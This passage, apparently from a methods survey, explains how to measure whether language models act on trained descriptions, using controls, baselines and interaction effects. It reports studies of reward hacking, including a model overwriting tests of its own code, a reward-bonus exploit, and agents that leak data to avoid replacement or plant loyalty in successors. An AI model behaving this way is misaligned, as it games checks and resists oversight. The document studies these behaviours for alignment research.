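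This suggests a control. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model uses the rule that chatbots answer in the language of their maker's city. The training data says that several invented companies are based in Vienna and that some of their chatbots answer in German. The test is whether the others do too. For the control, the experimenter trains a second copy of the model on the same companies and chatbots, in the same wording and the same number of texts, but with a *sham rule*: the Vienna chatbots answer in Korean. Nothing about Vienna implies Korean, so the second model can pass its test only by extending the pairing. Let *A* be the share of untaught chatbots that answer as the training pattern predicts. The part of the score that the pairing can't explain is then

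$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{sham}}$$

If 80% of replies fit the real rule and 70% fit the sham one, most of the apparent understanding is pattern completion. The first two columns of the table above show a version of this comparison. Gemma did almost as well with the wrong languages as with the right ones, whereas Qwen succeeded only with the right ones.

The Korean version may be a little unfair, because the model already associates Vienna with German and that association works against the Korean rule. A neutral sham, such as having the Vienna chatbots end each reply with a proverb, avoids this conflict, but ending with a proverb may be easier or harder than switching language. Running both versions would give a range of results.

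When the training text contains only descriptions, the sham can be a sentence that uses the same words together but doesn't describe replies, such as "Pangolin was launched at a German trade fair". The experimenter can then compare the rates of German replies in the same way.

### When word order hides a stored fact

Unlike shortcuts, which make a model look better than it is, the *reversal curse* makes it look worse. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to say that B is A, as with the mayor of Icardsville. Balesni and colleagues cite reports of it in models pretrained on ordinary text, models pretrained on synthetic text and finetuned models, so it isn't specific to one training method.

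This is less surprising given that models learn by predicting the next word. Training on "The chatbot made by Latent is Pangolin" raises the probability of "Pangolin" after "Latent", but doesn't directly train the model to produce "Latent" after "Pangolin". The model may therefore need separate training for each direction, even though a person would read the sentence as one fact that works both ways.

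A model that has learned a fact in only one direction can seem unable to reason in a two-hop test. To reply as Latent's AI, the model must first recall that Latent makes Pangolin. If every training document says "Pangolin was made by Latent", the model has practised only going from Pangolin to Latent. It may fail both the test and a direct question about which chatbot Latent makes, so it will seem not to know the fact at all. Asking who made Pangolin would show that it does know.

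The experimenter should therefore test each fact in the direction that the two-hop question needs, and write training documents in both orders. Balesni and colleagues tested the facts in the needed direction. Their models learned to go from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing, as the question requires, so the reversal curse can't explain why the models failed to combine the facts.

Word order also matters for filters. Balesni and colleagues expect a model to learn to predict "Showing" from "Russ" only if "Showing" comes later in the document. A search that ignores order will therefore remove some questions whose answers the model is very unlikely to have learned that way.

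### What filtering costs

Each filter shrinks the test and changes the mix of questions. Searching for shared documents removes questions about famous subjects first, because people write about those subjects in connection with many other topics. The remaining questions are about obscure people and odd combinations, where a model is more likely to lack one of the facts. Experimenters therefore usually keep only questions whose separate facts the model knows, which shrinks the set again.

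The cap on repeated answers excludes whole types of question. Questions about continents can't have ten different answers, so *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* had to leave them out. The cap would also exclude many rules of conduct. Narwhal has only two possible replies, so one of them must account for at least half of the right answers, and a rule about when to refuse a request has the same problem. For these rules, the experimenter has to balance the answers evenly and compare the score with 50%, or use a sham rule.

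Developers of commercial models keep most of their training data secret, so experimenters usually can't search it for documents that contain both the subject and the answer. They can search a public collection of web text instead. Finding the subject and answer together there is a good reason to drop a question, but not finding them together proves little, since the model may have trained on books, licensed archives or machine-written text that the collection lacks.

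Invented facts remove most of that uncertainty but introduce another. A model may store a fact from a short finetuning run differently from one that appeared thousands of times in pretraining. The jump from chance to 20% when one fact was real suggests that this difference matters. Balesni and colleagues found the jump surprising and left the explanation to future work. Until someone explains it, a model's failure to combine two invented facts is weak evidence that it couldn't combine two real ones.

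## What should the trained model be compared with?

Even a test without giveaways or shortcuts produces only a score, which doesn't show how much the description contributed. Out-of-context transfer is a difference between two scores. If *A* is a model's score on the application test, the size of the transfer is

$$T = A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{comparison}}$$

The second term is the *floor*, the score reached without the description. Different comparisons give different floors, so the same trained model can show a large effect or almost none.

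*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four models trained from scratch on text that differed in what it said about AI. The first model trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. Each trained model then chose between two possible actions in a set of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself.

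| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI choosing well | 9% | 6% |

In the first column, the documents about AI choosing well lowered the rate by 36 points compared with ordinary text, 22 points compared with the filtered text, and 42 points compared with the documents about AI choosing badly. Only the comparison with ordinary text measures the effect of adding those documents and changing nothing else.

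The wrong floor can also create an effect where there is none. In the second column, the documents about AI choosing badly made no difference, because the rate was 40% with or without them. Subtracting the filtered model's 22% would credit them with 18 points that the ordinary web text had already produced. (The added documents show AI systems acting, so they mix descriptions with demonstrations, but the subtraction works in the same way.)

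An experimenter testing a description can choose from at least five comparisons:

| Comparison | What subtracting it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Answers that are right by luck | Inflates transfer if the model already favoured the right answer, and hides it if the model favoured a wrong one |
| The model before finetuning | What the model already did | Usually inflates transfer, because finetuning teaches other things too, but hides it if finetuning damages the model |
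| A model trained on unrelated text | The effect of further training in general | Usually inflates transfer, because the documents' topic, style and vocabulary still count towards it |
| A model trained on the same data minus the description | What the rest of the data teaches | Inflates transfer if the description's words have an effect apart from its meaning, and hides it if the remaining data implies the rule |
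| A model trained on the same words with the opposite claim | The effect of the topic and vocabulary | Inflates transfer if the opposite claim also changes behaviour, and hides it if the model overlooks the word "not" |

### Guessing and the model before finetuning

A model that picked at random in the two-choice scenarios would choose the misaligned action half the time. Compared with guessing, the 51% rate looks like no effect, although it is 6 points above the rate for ordinary text. Guessing is a good baseline only if the model had no preference before training. For open-ended tasks such as replying in German, the guessing rate is near zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

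Comparing the trained model with the same model before finetuning accounts for its existing preferences, including any tendency to act on a claim it already treated as plausible. GPT-3-175B scored 2% on the seven chatbots before training on paraphrased descriptions and 17% after, so the transfer by this measure was 15 percentage points.

But finetuning may also teach a model to give short answers, keep to a format or play a character, and any of these could raise the score even if the model hasn't learned the rule. The 15 points would include such gains. A model that writes less coherently after finetuning may also fail the test even though it knows the rule.

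### Further training on other text

Comparing the trained model with a second copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text controls for the effect of longer training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) includes this kind of comparison, although it studies how models learn from their prompts. The researchers continued pretraining copies of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model, for a billion tokens. One copy was trained only on ordinary documents, another on a mixture with 3% synthetic documents, and three more on passages from real text that define a term and later use it.

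The copy trained with synthetic documents generated exactly the right answer 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the copy trained on ordinary documents, so more training can't explain the improvement. Real passages that define terms and then use them did no better than ordinary documents, which suggests that seeing this pattern isn't enough either. But the synthetic documents may differ from the others in many ways, and according to the paper, the comparison doesn't isolate which property matters.

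The same limit would apply to Pangolin. A model finetuned on encyclopedia articles would also have extra training, but none of it on text about chatbots that speak foreign languages. If such text makes a model more likely to reply in German whichever chatbot it plays, this comparison would count the change as transfer from the Pangolin description.

### Removing one chatbot's description

Berglund and colleagues trained a control model for their Experiment 3, which tested whether a description could help a model exploit a flaw in a reward. They finetuned LLaMA-7B on 300 descriptions of each of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, and on demonstrations for two of the others. The control model had the same data without the Pangolin descriptions, which made up just under a tenth of the total.

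Both models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompts asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The reward for a reply *y* was

$$R(y) = s(y) + 10\,g(y)$$

where *s* measures how positive the review sounds, from 0 to 1, and *g* is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 if it isn't. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German, so a model had to produce some German by itself before it could learn that German paid.

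After 500 training steps, the model finetuned on text about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The control model never discovered the bonus for German. It learned to write more positive reviews, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95, much like that of LLaMA without the first round of finetuning. The averages for each model come from 50 runs, with five repeats of the finetuning and ten repeats of reinforcement learning after each.

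Both models were trained on text that describes other chatbots speaking foreign languages and shows one of them replying in French. They also had the same reward and prompts, so the difference must come from the Pangolin documents.

The rewards don't show how large the transfer was, though. The nearly tenfold gap depends on the 10 in the formula, and a bonus of 100 would have made it nearly a hundredfold without any change in behaviour. Even the 88% mostly reflects what happened after the model found the bonus. If a model replies in German with probability *p*, the chance that it does so at least once in *N* attempts is

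$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 10,000 attempts, a model that uses German once in a thousand replies is almost certain to find the bonus, but one that uses it once in a million has only a 1% chance. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly amplify a tiny initial difference. In the Narwhal experiment, the descriptions said that Narwhal speaks Spanish, and there were no demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, the model replied in Spanish as Narwhal about 0.01% of the time, which suggests that the initial difference may have been tiny.

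The control also does not show whether the meaning of the descriptions mattered, because a model that had learned only to associate "Pangolin" with "German" might have found the bonus too.

A smaller flaw is that the control trained on 300 fewer documents. When Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, they removed 9.3% of their pretraining text and made up the difference by repeating remaining documents. For Pangolin, an experimenter could add 300 descriptions of an eleventh chatbot to the control's training data.

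### Reversing the claim

An experimenter can separate the effect of a claim from the effect of its words by training a second model on the opposite claim. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this in 2025 work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They studied *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request.

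Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. Words related to reward hacking and machine learning are about equally common in both sets, so a model that responded only to the vocabulary should change in the same way after training on either set.

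The researchers then gave the models tasks that invited cheating. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and the reward hack was to exaggerate its features or play down its faults. The models reasoned on a scratchpad before answering, so they could recall the claims in writing before they acted. The table gives results for Haiku and for XL, which belongs to an internal series of models of different sizes. "Reward-seeking reasoning" means that the model's scratchpad showed it trying to maximise its reward.

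| Model and measure | Before finetuning | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking rose after training on one set of documents and fell after training on the other, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. But reward-seeking reasoning rose after both. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the "never" documents also discuss maximising reward, to argue that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

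Having all three scores makes it possible to estimate how much of a change came from the claim and how much from reading about the topic. Let *A*₀ be the score before finetuning, *A*₊ the score after the "always" documents and *A*₋ the score after the "never" documents. If the two claims push behaviour equally hard in opposite directions, then

$$\text{topic} = \frac{A_+ + A_-}{2} - A_0, \qquad \text{claim} = \frac{A_+ - A_-}{2}$$

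For XL, this calculation attributes 2.8 points of the 4.4-point rise in reward hacking to the claim and 1.6 to the topic. Of the 6.8-point rise in reward-seeking reasoning, it attributes only about 2.6 points to the claim and about 4.3 to the topic. The calculation assumes that the two opposing claims have equally large effects, which is doubtful because a rate of 4.7% has much more room to rise than to fall. If the "never" claim had a weaker effect for that reason, the calculation overstates the topic's effect.

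Subtracting the "never" score from the "always" score gives 5.6 points for reward hacking. This is a fair measure of how far apart the two claims moved the scores, but it overstates the rise after the "always" documents, because 1.2 of those points come from the fall after the "never" documents.

The two sets differed in size and content. The "always" set had 149.9 million tokens and the "never" set had 92.3 million, because the researchers had added three facts to the "always" set to strengthen the connection between seeking reward and reward hacking. They think the difference in size mattered little, because most of the change in behaviour happened within the first 59 million tokens of training. But the added facts were presumably in the mixture from the start, so they may have made the "always" documents more persuasive even during those first 59 million tokens.

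Two of the smaller models were also exceptions. The L model didn't reward hack more after finetuning on the "always" documents, and the researchers don't know why. The S model didn't reward hack less after finetuning on the "never" documents. The researchers suspect it wasn't capable enough, since 10–15% of its responses were off task both before and after finetuning.

Finetuning on the synthetic documents also made models worse at other tasks, such as writing correct Python. This complicates the comparison with the model before finetuning, because some of the criteria for reward hacking were vague. One criterion was whether the response used overly complex or pretentious language, which a weaker model might do without trying to cheat. Both finetuned models went through similar training, so comparing them with each other should remove much of this problem.

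### After further training

Hu and colleagues also tested which effects survived later training. They put the Haiku models through either supervised finetuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, or reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The most serious behaviour was trying to overwrite the tests for the model's own code. After a light round of training that rewarded only correct formatting, the "always" model did this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that saw neither set of documents. More realistic training brought the rate to zero or within error of zero.

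Reward hacking remained slightly higher after the "always" documents under every method, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The reduction from the "never" documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised finetuning. The researchers call the work preliminary and expect the effects to weaken further if both methods are applied in sequence, as a developer would do.

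The comparison model has to go through the same later training, because that training changes the baseline rate of the behavior. In this study, the rate at which models flattered users' political views varied a lot between training methods even without the synthetic documents. Later training can also reverse a difference. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on text about AI choosing badly initially chose more misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary text, but it chose fewer after both received the same later training.

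### Which of two conditions moved?

When two opposed conditions give different results, one of them may account for the whole difference. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024, first published in 2023) includes a third condition that helps show which condition is responsible.

They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, called aliases, and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, on questions and answers about these aliases. The training text also included definitions linking an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers in the training data, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

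In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was wider when the questions asked for the name directly, as in "What is the name of xyz?" The training loss was essentially the same for all the definitions, so the model had learned to predict their text equally well, but it later made more use of those with the reliable tag.

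This looks as if the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. But the second stage also included definitions with a new tag that the model had never seen. On the question about names, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. If *R*, *U* and *N* are the scores for the reliable, unreliable and new tags, then

$$R - U = (R - N) + (N - U)$$

Here *R* − *N* is negative, so the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags comes entirely from the unreliable tag's low score. If the new tag is a fair neutral point, the model learned to discount a bad source but not to give extra weight to a good one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained on the data from both stages together, the reliable tag scored higher than the new one.

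The new tag may not be a fair neutral point, because it was unfamiliar as well as untested. A better one might be a tag that appears just as often in the first stage and is right half the time. In a similar but separate experiment, both tags were right half the time, and the model no longer treated definitions differently according to their tag.

### Scoring above zero without the facts

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked about aliases that had never appeared in training. The model couldn't know who these aliases stood for, but it still scored above zero because some questions were effectively multiple choice. There were six questions about each person, including one about gender, and the full set contained 2,000 men and 2,000 women. A model that always answered "male" to the gender question and got everything else wrong would be right about one time in twelve. Guessing common occupations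 would raise the score further.

Unseen aliases are a better baseline here than the model before finetuning. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one, and the accepted dates had unusual forms such as "19 century" and "1910s". Before finetuning, the model hadn't seen this format, so it would probably write dates differently and score lower. Subtracting that score from the finetuned model's score would count learning the format as learning who the aliases stood for.

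Another group of aliases had questions and answers in the training data but no definitions. The model did better on these than on unseen aliases, since some answers help predict others. For example, a person born in the 18th century must have died in the 18th or 19th. Adding definitions that agreed with the answers raised the score, and adding definitions that conflicted with them lowered it slightly. So the model had learned something even from the unreliable definitions, perhaps just because the alias and the name appeared together.

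### Choosing the comparison

The best way to choose a comparison model is to name the other factor that might explain the trained model's higher score, then pick a model whose score that factor would raise equally. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels the factor's effect. If the factor raises only the trained model's score, its effect stays in the difference and looks like transfer.

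Suppose a model finetuned on the Pangolin description replies in German to 40% of questions. This could be because training on any text about multilingual chatbots makes a model more likely to switch languages. The right comparison for testing that explanation is a model trained on text about the other multilingual chatbots but not about Pangolin. Alternatively, the finetuned model might merely link "Pangolin" with "German". Testing that requires a comparison model trained on text that uses both words together in a different claim.

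It's risky for that claim to depend on a "not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a smaller test without the first stage of training, using "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model was better at naming the person after "is" definitions than after "is not" definitions, but no better at working out attributes such as the person's country. An experimenter who asked only about attributes might therefore conclude that the model had ignored the claim.

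A pair of positive claims avoids this problem. The experimenter could train one model on "Pangolin answers in German, and Raccoon answers in French" and another on the same sentence with the languages swapped. Both training sets would contain the same words equally often, and each model would serve as the control for the other. A third model, trained on no text about either chatbot, would show how often each language appears without that training.

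## How is the effect of a description separated from that of examples?

The models discussed so far were mostly trained on descriptions of a rule, without demonstrations of it. Developers rarely train that way. A company that wanted Pangolin to answer in German would probably train it on both documents that say it does and transcripts of it doing so. If the model then replied in German, the transcripts alone may have been enough. The company would want to know whether the documents had any effect, because it needs them to cover cases the transcripts don't.

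### Four training sets

An experimenter can find out by training four models. The scores below are invented.

| Training text about Pangolin | German replies |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Descriptions only | 10% |
| Demonstrations only | 40% |
| Both | 80% |

The descriptions add 10 points by themselves and 40 points on top of the demonstrations. The difference between those two gains is the *interaction*:

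$$I = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{demo}}) - (A_{\text{desc}} - A_{\text{neither}})$$

Here the interaction is 30 points. A positive interaction means that the descriptions have a larger effect when the model also sees demonstrations. The model may use the descriptions to work out which lesson to draw from the demonstrations, or it may learn from the demonstrations to act on what it has read about itself. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. If it is negative, they overlap, and the demonstrations already produce part of the effect that the descriptions would have alone.

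Each model should get the same amount of training, with unrelated text making up any difference. Training only the last two models takes less compute and still measures what the descriptions add to the demonstrations, but it can't show whether the descriptions would have worked alone.

### When descriptions and demonstrations disagree

Another approach is to make the description and the examples predict different behaviour. Meinke and Evans did this in *Tell, don't show* with Llama-2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta. They used 24 demonstrations in which users asked for help with an ailing body part or a broken household object, one for each of twelve body parts and twelve objects. The assistant refused every question about a body part, starting with "Sorry", and answered every question about an object, starting with "Sure".

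Four more body parts and four more objects appeared only in descriptions. For two of the body parts and two of the objects, the descriptions said that AI assistants should always answer questions about the item. For the other four items, they said that assistants should always refuse. GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of each instruction. If the descriptions said to answer questions about hips, a model that followed the demonstrations would reply "Sorry" to a question about a hip, while one that followed the descriptions would reply "Sure".

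The measure is the change in the log-odds of "Sure" over "Sorry", counted in the direction the description points, relative to a model trained on the demonstrations alone. Let *s* be +1 if the descriptions say to answer questions about item *x* and −1 if they say to refuse:

$$E = s\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{P_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{demo}}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{P_{\text{demo}}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}\right)$$

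The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Splitting the instructions evenly is a control similar to training on opposite claims. If the extra text only made the model more likely to say "Sure" to everything, the change would count as positive for half the items and negative for the other half, so the average would be zero.

The model trained on demonstrations alone had learned the pattern well, choosing the expected word for 95% of questions about the held-out items and giving "Sure" a median probability of 1% for a body part. Adding the descriptions moved the log-odds by 0.58 nats on average (±0.36, a 95% interval from 20 training runs). The researchers also tried adding accurate descriptions of items that the demonstrations covered, to give the model evidence that descriptions predict behaviour. This didn't visibly help, as the effect was then 0.42 nats (±0.36).

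The descriptions therefore had an effect that the demonstrations can't explain. Without the two missing models, though, the experiment doesn't show whether that effect depended on the demonstrations.

### How large is 0.58?

Adding *E* to the log-odds multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *E*. A starting probability *p* becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{E}}{1 - p + p\,e^{E}}$$

Meinke and Evans write that 0.58 nats is equivalent to moving from a 1% chance of "Sure" to 3%. This is a slip. The odds grow by a factor of 1.79, which takes 1% to about 1.8%. Reaching 3% would take about 1.12 nats, more than the upper end of their interval. (In the appendix, they correctly convert another result, 0.34 nats, to a move from 20% to 26%.)

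| Before | After a shift of 0.58 nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.4% |

At a probability of 1%, users would not notice the change, but at 50%, the same shift in log-odds would change about one reply in seven. Either measure alone can easily mislead a reader, because log-odds are better for detecting whether a description had any influence on a model that is already nearly certain, while probabilities are better for judging whether the influence matters in practice.

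The choice of scale can determine whether there is an interaction. Suppose the four models score 1% with neither kind of text, 2% with descriptions alone, 50% with demonstrations alone and 67% with both. In percentage points, descriptions add 1 on their own and 17 when combined with demonstrations, which looks like a strong interaction. In log-odds, they add about 0.7 in both cases, so there is no interaction. It is safest to publish all four rates.

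### Model size and matching words

To test larger models, Meinke and Evans had GPT-3 and Llama-2 models write short profiles of teachers from different countries. In some runs, 80% of the European teachers in the demonstrations were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. In other runs, they reversed the genders. They wrote descriptions of six other countries, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. In each pair, they described nearly all teachers as women in one country and as men in the other.

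The table gives the average effect in nats. The first row is the basic test, and the other rows are versions in which it is harder to succeed by matching words.

| Version | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital, not the country | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
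| Descriptions name cities, not the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions say "men" or "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

The largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect was less than twice as large. With accurate descriptions of demonstrated countries added, the difference almost vanished (0.61 against 0.64). The researchers had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, as Berglund and colleagues' results suggested, but found no strong evidence of this. All of these models are now old, so the flat trend is weak evidence about current ones.

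The basic test already included the best protection against word matching. About half of the descriptions said that nearly all teachers in a country were men, and the rest said that almost none were women. Words for both sexes therefore appeared about equally often with each country, so a model that had linked the country with those words would have been pushed toward both sexes. The harder versions added further protection, and under them the effects shrank but stayed positive, and most were statistically significant.

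In another version, the profiles gave the teacher's name before the gender, so the gender was usually settled once the model generated a name such as Juan or Maria. The descriptions never mentioned these names. Llama-2 7B's predictions still shifted by 0.87 nats, though this result comes from only one training run per set of texts.

The appendix adds tests on weather reports. The demonstrations grew steadily rainier from January to October, and the descriptions called November sunny and December rainy, or the reverse. The effect was 0.34 (±0.17). When rainy and sunny months alternated, it was 0.33 (±0.24). But when the researchers used alternating years instead of months, the effect was −0.01 (±0.22) over four runs. They found this surprising and didn't explain it.

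### The same demonstrations with different explanations

Demonstrations often fit more than one rule, and a description could settle which one the model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on documents about a model's intended values. They did this after pretraining but before finetuning, a stage known as *midtraining*.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B received different documents and were then finetuned on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats were identical, so they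 can't account for the difference. Models given only the documents showed the values less strongly.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated the interaction for both values. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral-Nemo had an interaction of about 20 points for affordability but only 1 point for America. Each result came from a single training run, and the researchers had to recreate some of the materials, so part of the inconsistency may be noise.

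The interaction can be positive even when the combination doesn't give the highest score. OLMo was more pro-American after the documents alone than after the documents and the cheese chats, yet its interaction for America was about 9 points. This is possible only if the chats alone made OLMo less pro-American and the documents weakened that effect.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The documents discussed how a model should think about its own replacement. The demonstrations were simple conversations with written reasoning, and none resembled the test. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

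| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The researchers write that neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone come close to the combined result. This slightly overstates the case for Qwen3, where demonstrations alone achieved 40 of the 47 points of improvement. When Baines and colleagues re-measured the released Qwen3 models, they got 14.0% with demonstrations and 10.7% with both, so adding the documents improved the result by only about 3 points. Their Qwen2.5 figures, 47.9% with demonstrations and 3.3% with both, support the original result.

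Whether there is an interaction depends on the rate after training on the documents alone. Adding the documents to the demonstrations lowered Qwen3's rate by 7 percentage points. If the documents alone lowered it from 54% to below 47%, their effect in percentage points was smaller in combination than alone. In log-odds, the threshold is about 35%. A rate of 40% would therefore mean that the documents and demonstrations weakened each other's effect in percentage points but strengthened it in log-odds. Qwen2.5's result is less ambiguous, because the documents alone would have had to lower its rate from 68% to below 25% to match their effect in combination.

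Counting how many demonstrations the documents can replace avoids having to choose a scale. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a comparable misbehaviour rate, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misbehaviour rate came close to zero with or without the documents. These figures come from one training run per setting.

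### Documents that contain examples

Baines and colleagues also built a larger crossed experiment around an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter, a list of rules for choosing a crew by its qualifications and recent workload. Another set described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The demonstrations were ambiguous because the correct crew under the charter was always the cheapest one too, which was never the case in the tests. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew.

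| Documents | No demonstrations | Ambiguous demonstrations | Ambiguous, except 2% that favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 16% | 37% | 5% |
| About the charter | 33% | 90% | 13% |

The first two columns give an interaction of 36 points, but the first column is misleading because many replies without demonstrations were unreadable to the scoring program. This was true of 57% of replies from the model trained on unrelated text and 26% from the model trained on the charter documents. If we count only the replies that chose either the charter's crew or the cheapest one, both models chose the charter's crew about 70% of the time without demonstrations. The documents alone therefore produced more usable replies but didn't make the model more likely to favour the charter over the price. With the ambiguous demonstrations, the same calculation gives 40% without the charter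 documents and 93% with them. The interaction is then about 52 points, and almost all of the documents' effect depends on the demonstrations.

The last column shows how easily demonstrations can outweigh documents. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations lowered the rate from 90% to 13%. The researchers say this erases the effect of midtraining. That is nearly true in percentage points, where the documents' contribution falls from 53 to 8, but in log-odds it falls from 2.7 to 1.0, so over a third of it remains. The model could still answer questions about the charter about as well as before, so a test that asks it to restate the charter would have missed the change.

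About half of the charter documents worked through a case, with named crews and the correct choice, so they weren't pure descriptions. The researchers replaced these cases with general discussion and trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on the result. After ambiguous demonstrations, the model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% when trained on the usual documents and 22% when trained on unrelated text. Roughly two thirds of the gain over unrelated text had therefore depended on the worked cases.

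Examples may account for part of the remaining third too. The researchers filtered the documents by the instructions given to the models that wrote them, and one of the published "qualitative" documents still compares two named crews and says which should come first. But removing the worked cases made almost no difference for the rule about the cheapest crew. That rule fits in one sentence, while the charter is a procedure with several tests and tie-breaks, so worked cases may matter mainly when a rule is hard to carry out from its description.

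### Is a story a description or a demonstration?

Much of the text that developers use for midtraining tells stories about AI systems. A story shows someone following a rule, which makes it a demonstration as defined here. But it doesn't look like the chat transcripts that researchers usually mean by the word. The difference becomes clearer if we separate what each text contains:

| Training text | States the rule | Shows a case | Written as the model's own reply |
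|---|---|---|---|
| "Pangolin answers in German" | Yes | No | No |
| A news story in which Pangolin greets a customer in German | No | Yes | No |
| A manual that states the rule and works through a case | Yes | Yes | No |
| A transcript of Pangolin replying in German | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first row with the last changes everything at once, so if the transcript works better, the reason could be that it shows a case or that it has the same format as the test.

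Researchers at OpenAI tested how stories affect a model roughly the size of o4-mini. They took documents from Tice and colleagues' collection and trained one copy of the model on about 230,000 in which AI systems choose well, and another on the same number in which AI systems choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, and no safety training.

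On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests of chat behaviour, the two copies trained on stories scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On one test, the copy trained on stories of AI systems choosing badly behaved better than the one trained on stories of them choosing well. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. The researchers suggest that training on the subject at all may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the story did.

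This is weak evidence against descriptions, because the documents were about fictional AI systems and didn't set out rules for the model itself. The researchers list knowledge of a model's specification and demonstrations of behaviour among the kinds of data still to try. Later training also included no examples of good conduct to combine with the stories, and in the charter experiment the documents had little effect without demonstrations. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment on tests unlike the training text. In their summary they attribute the improvement to both kinds of text together, so it's unclear from the summary how much came from the stated principles and how much from the stories.

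In a 2026 study, Google DeepMind researchers wrote a list of good traits and trained Gemini 3 Flash on blog posts, emails and other documents about a world in which Gemini has those traits. They then finetuned it on chats in which the assistant displays the traits. The chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the chats.

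The documents were much better than the chats at teaching the model to list the traits when asked about important values. But early versions trained on documents could recall the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The documents were also full of examples, because the researchers planned which trait each one would illustrate, what Gemini would do and why. They differed from the chats mainly in format and point of view, so these results don't compare descriptions with demonstrations.

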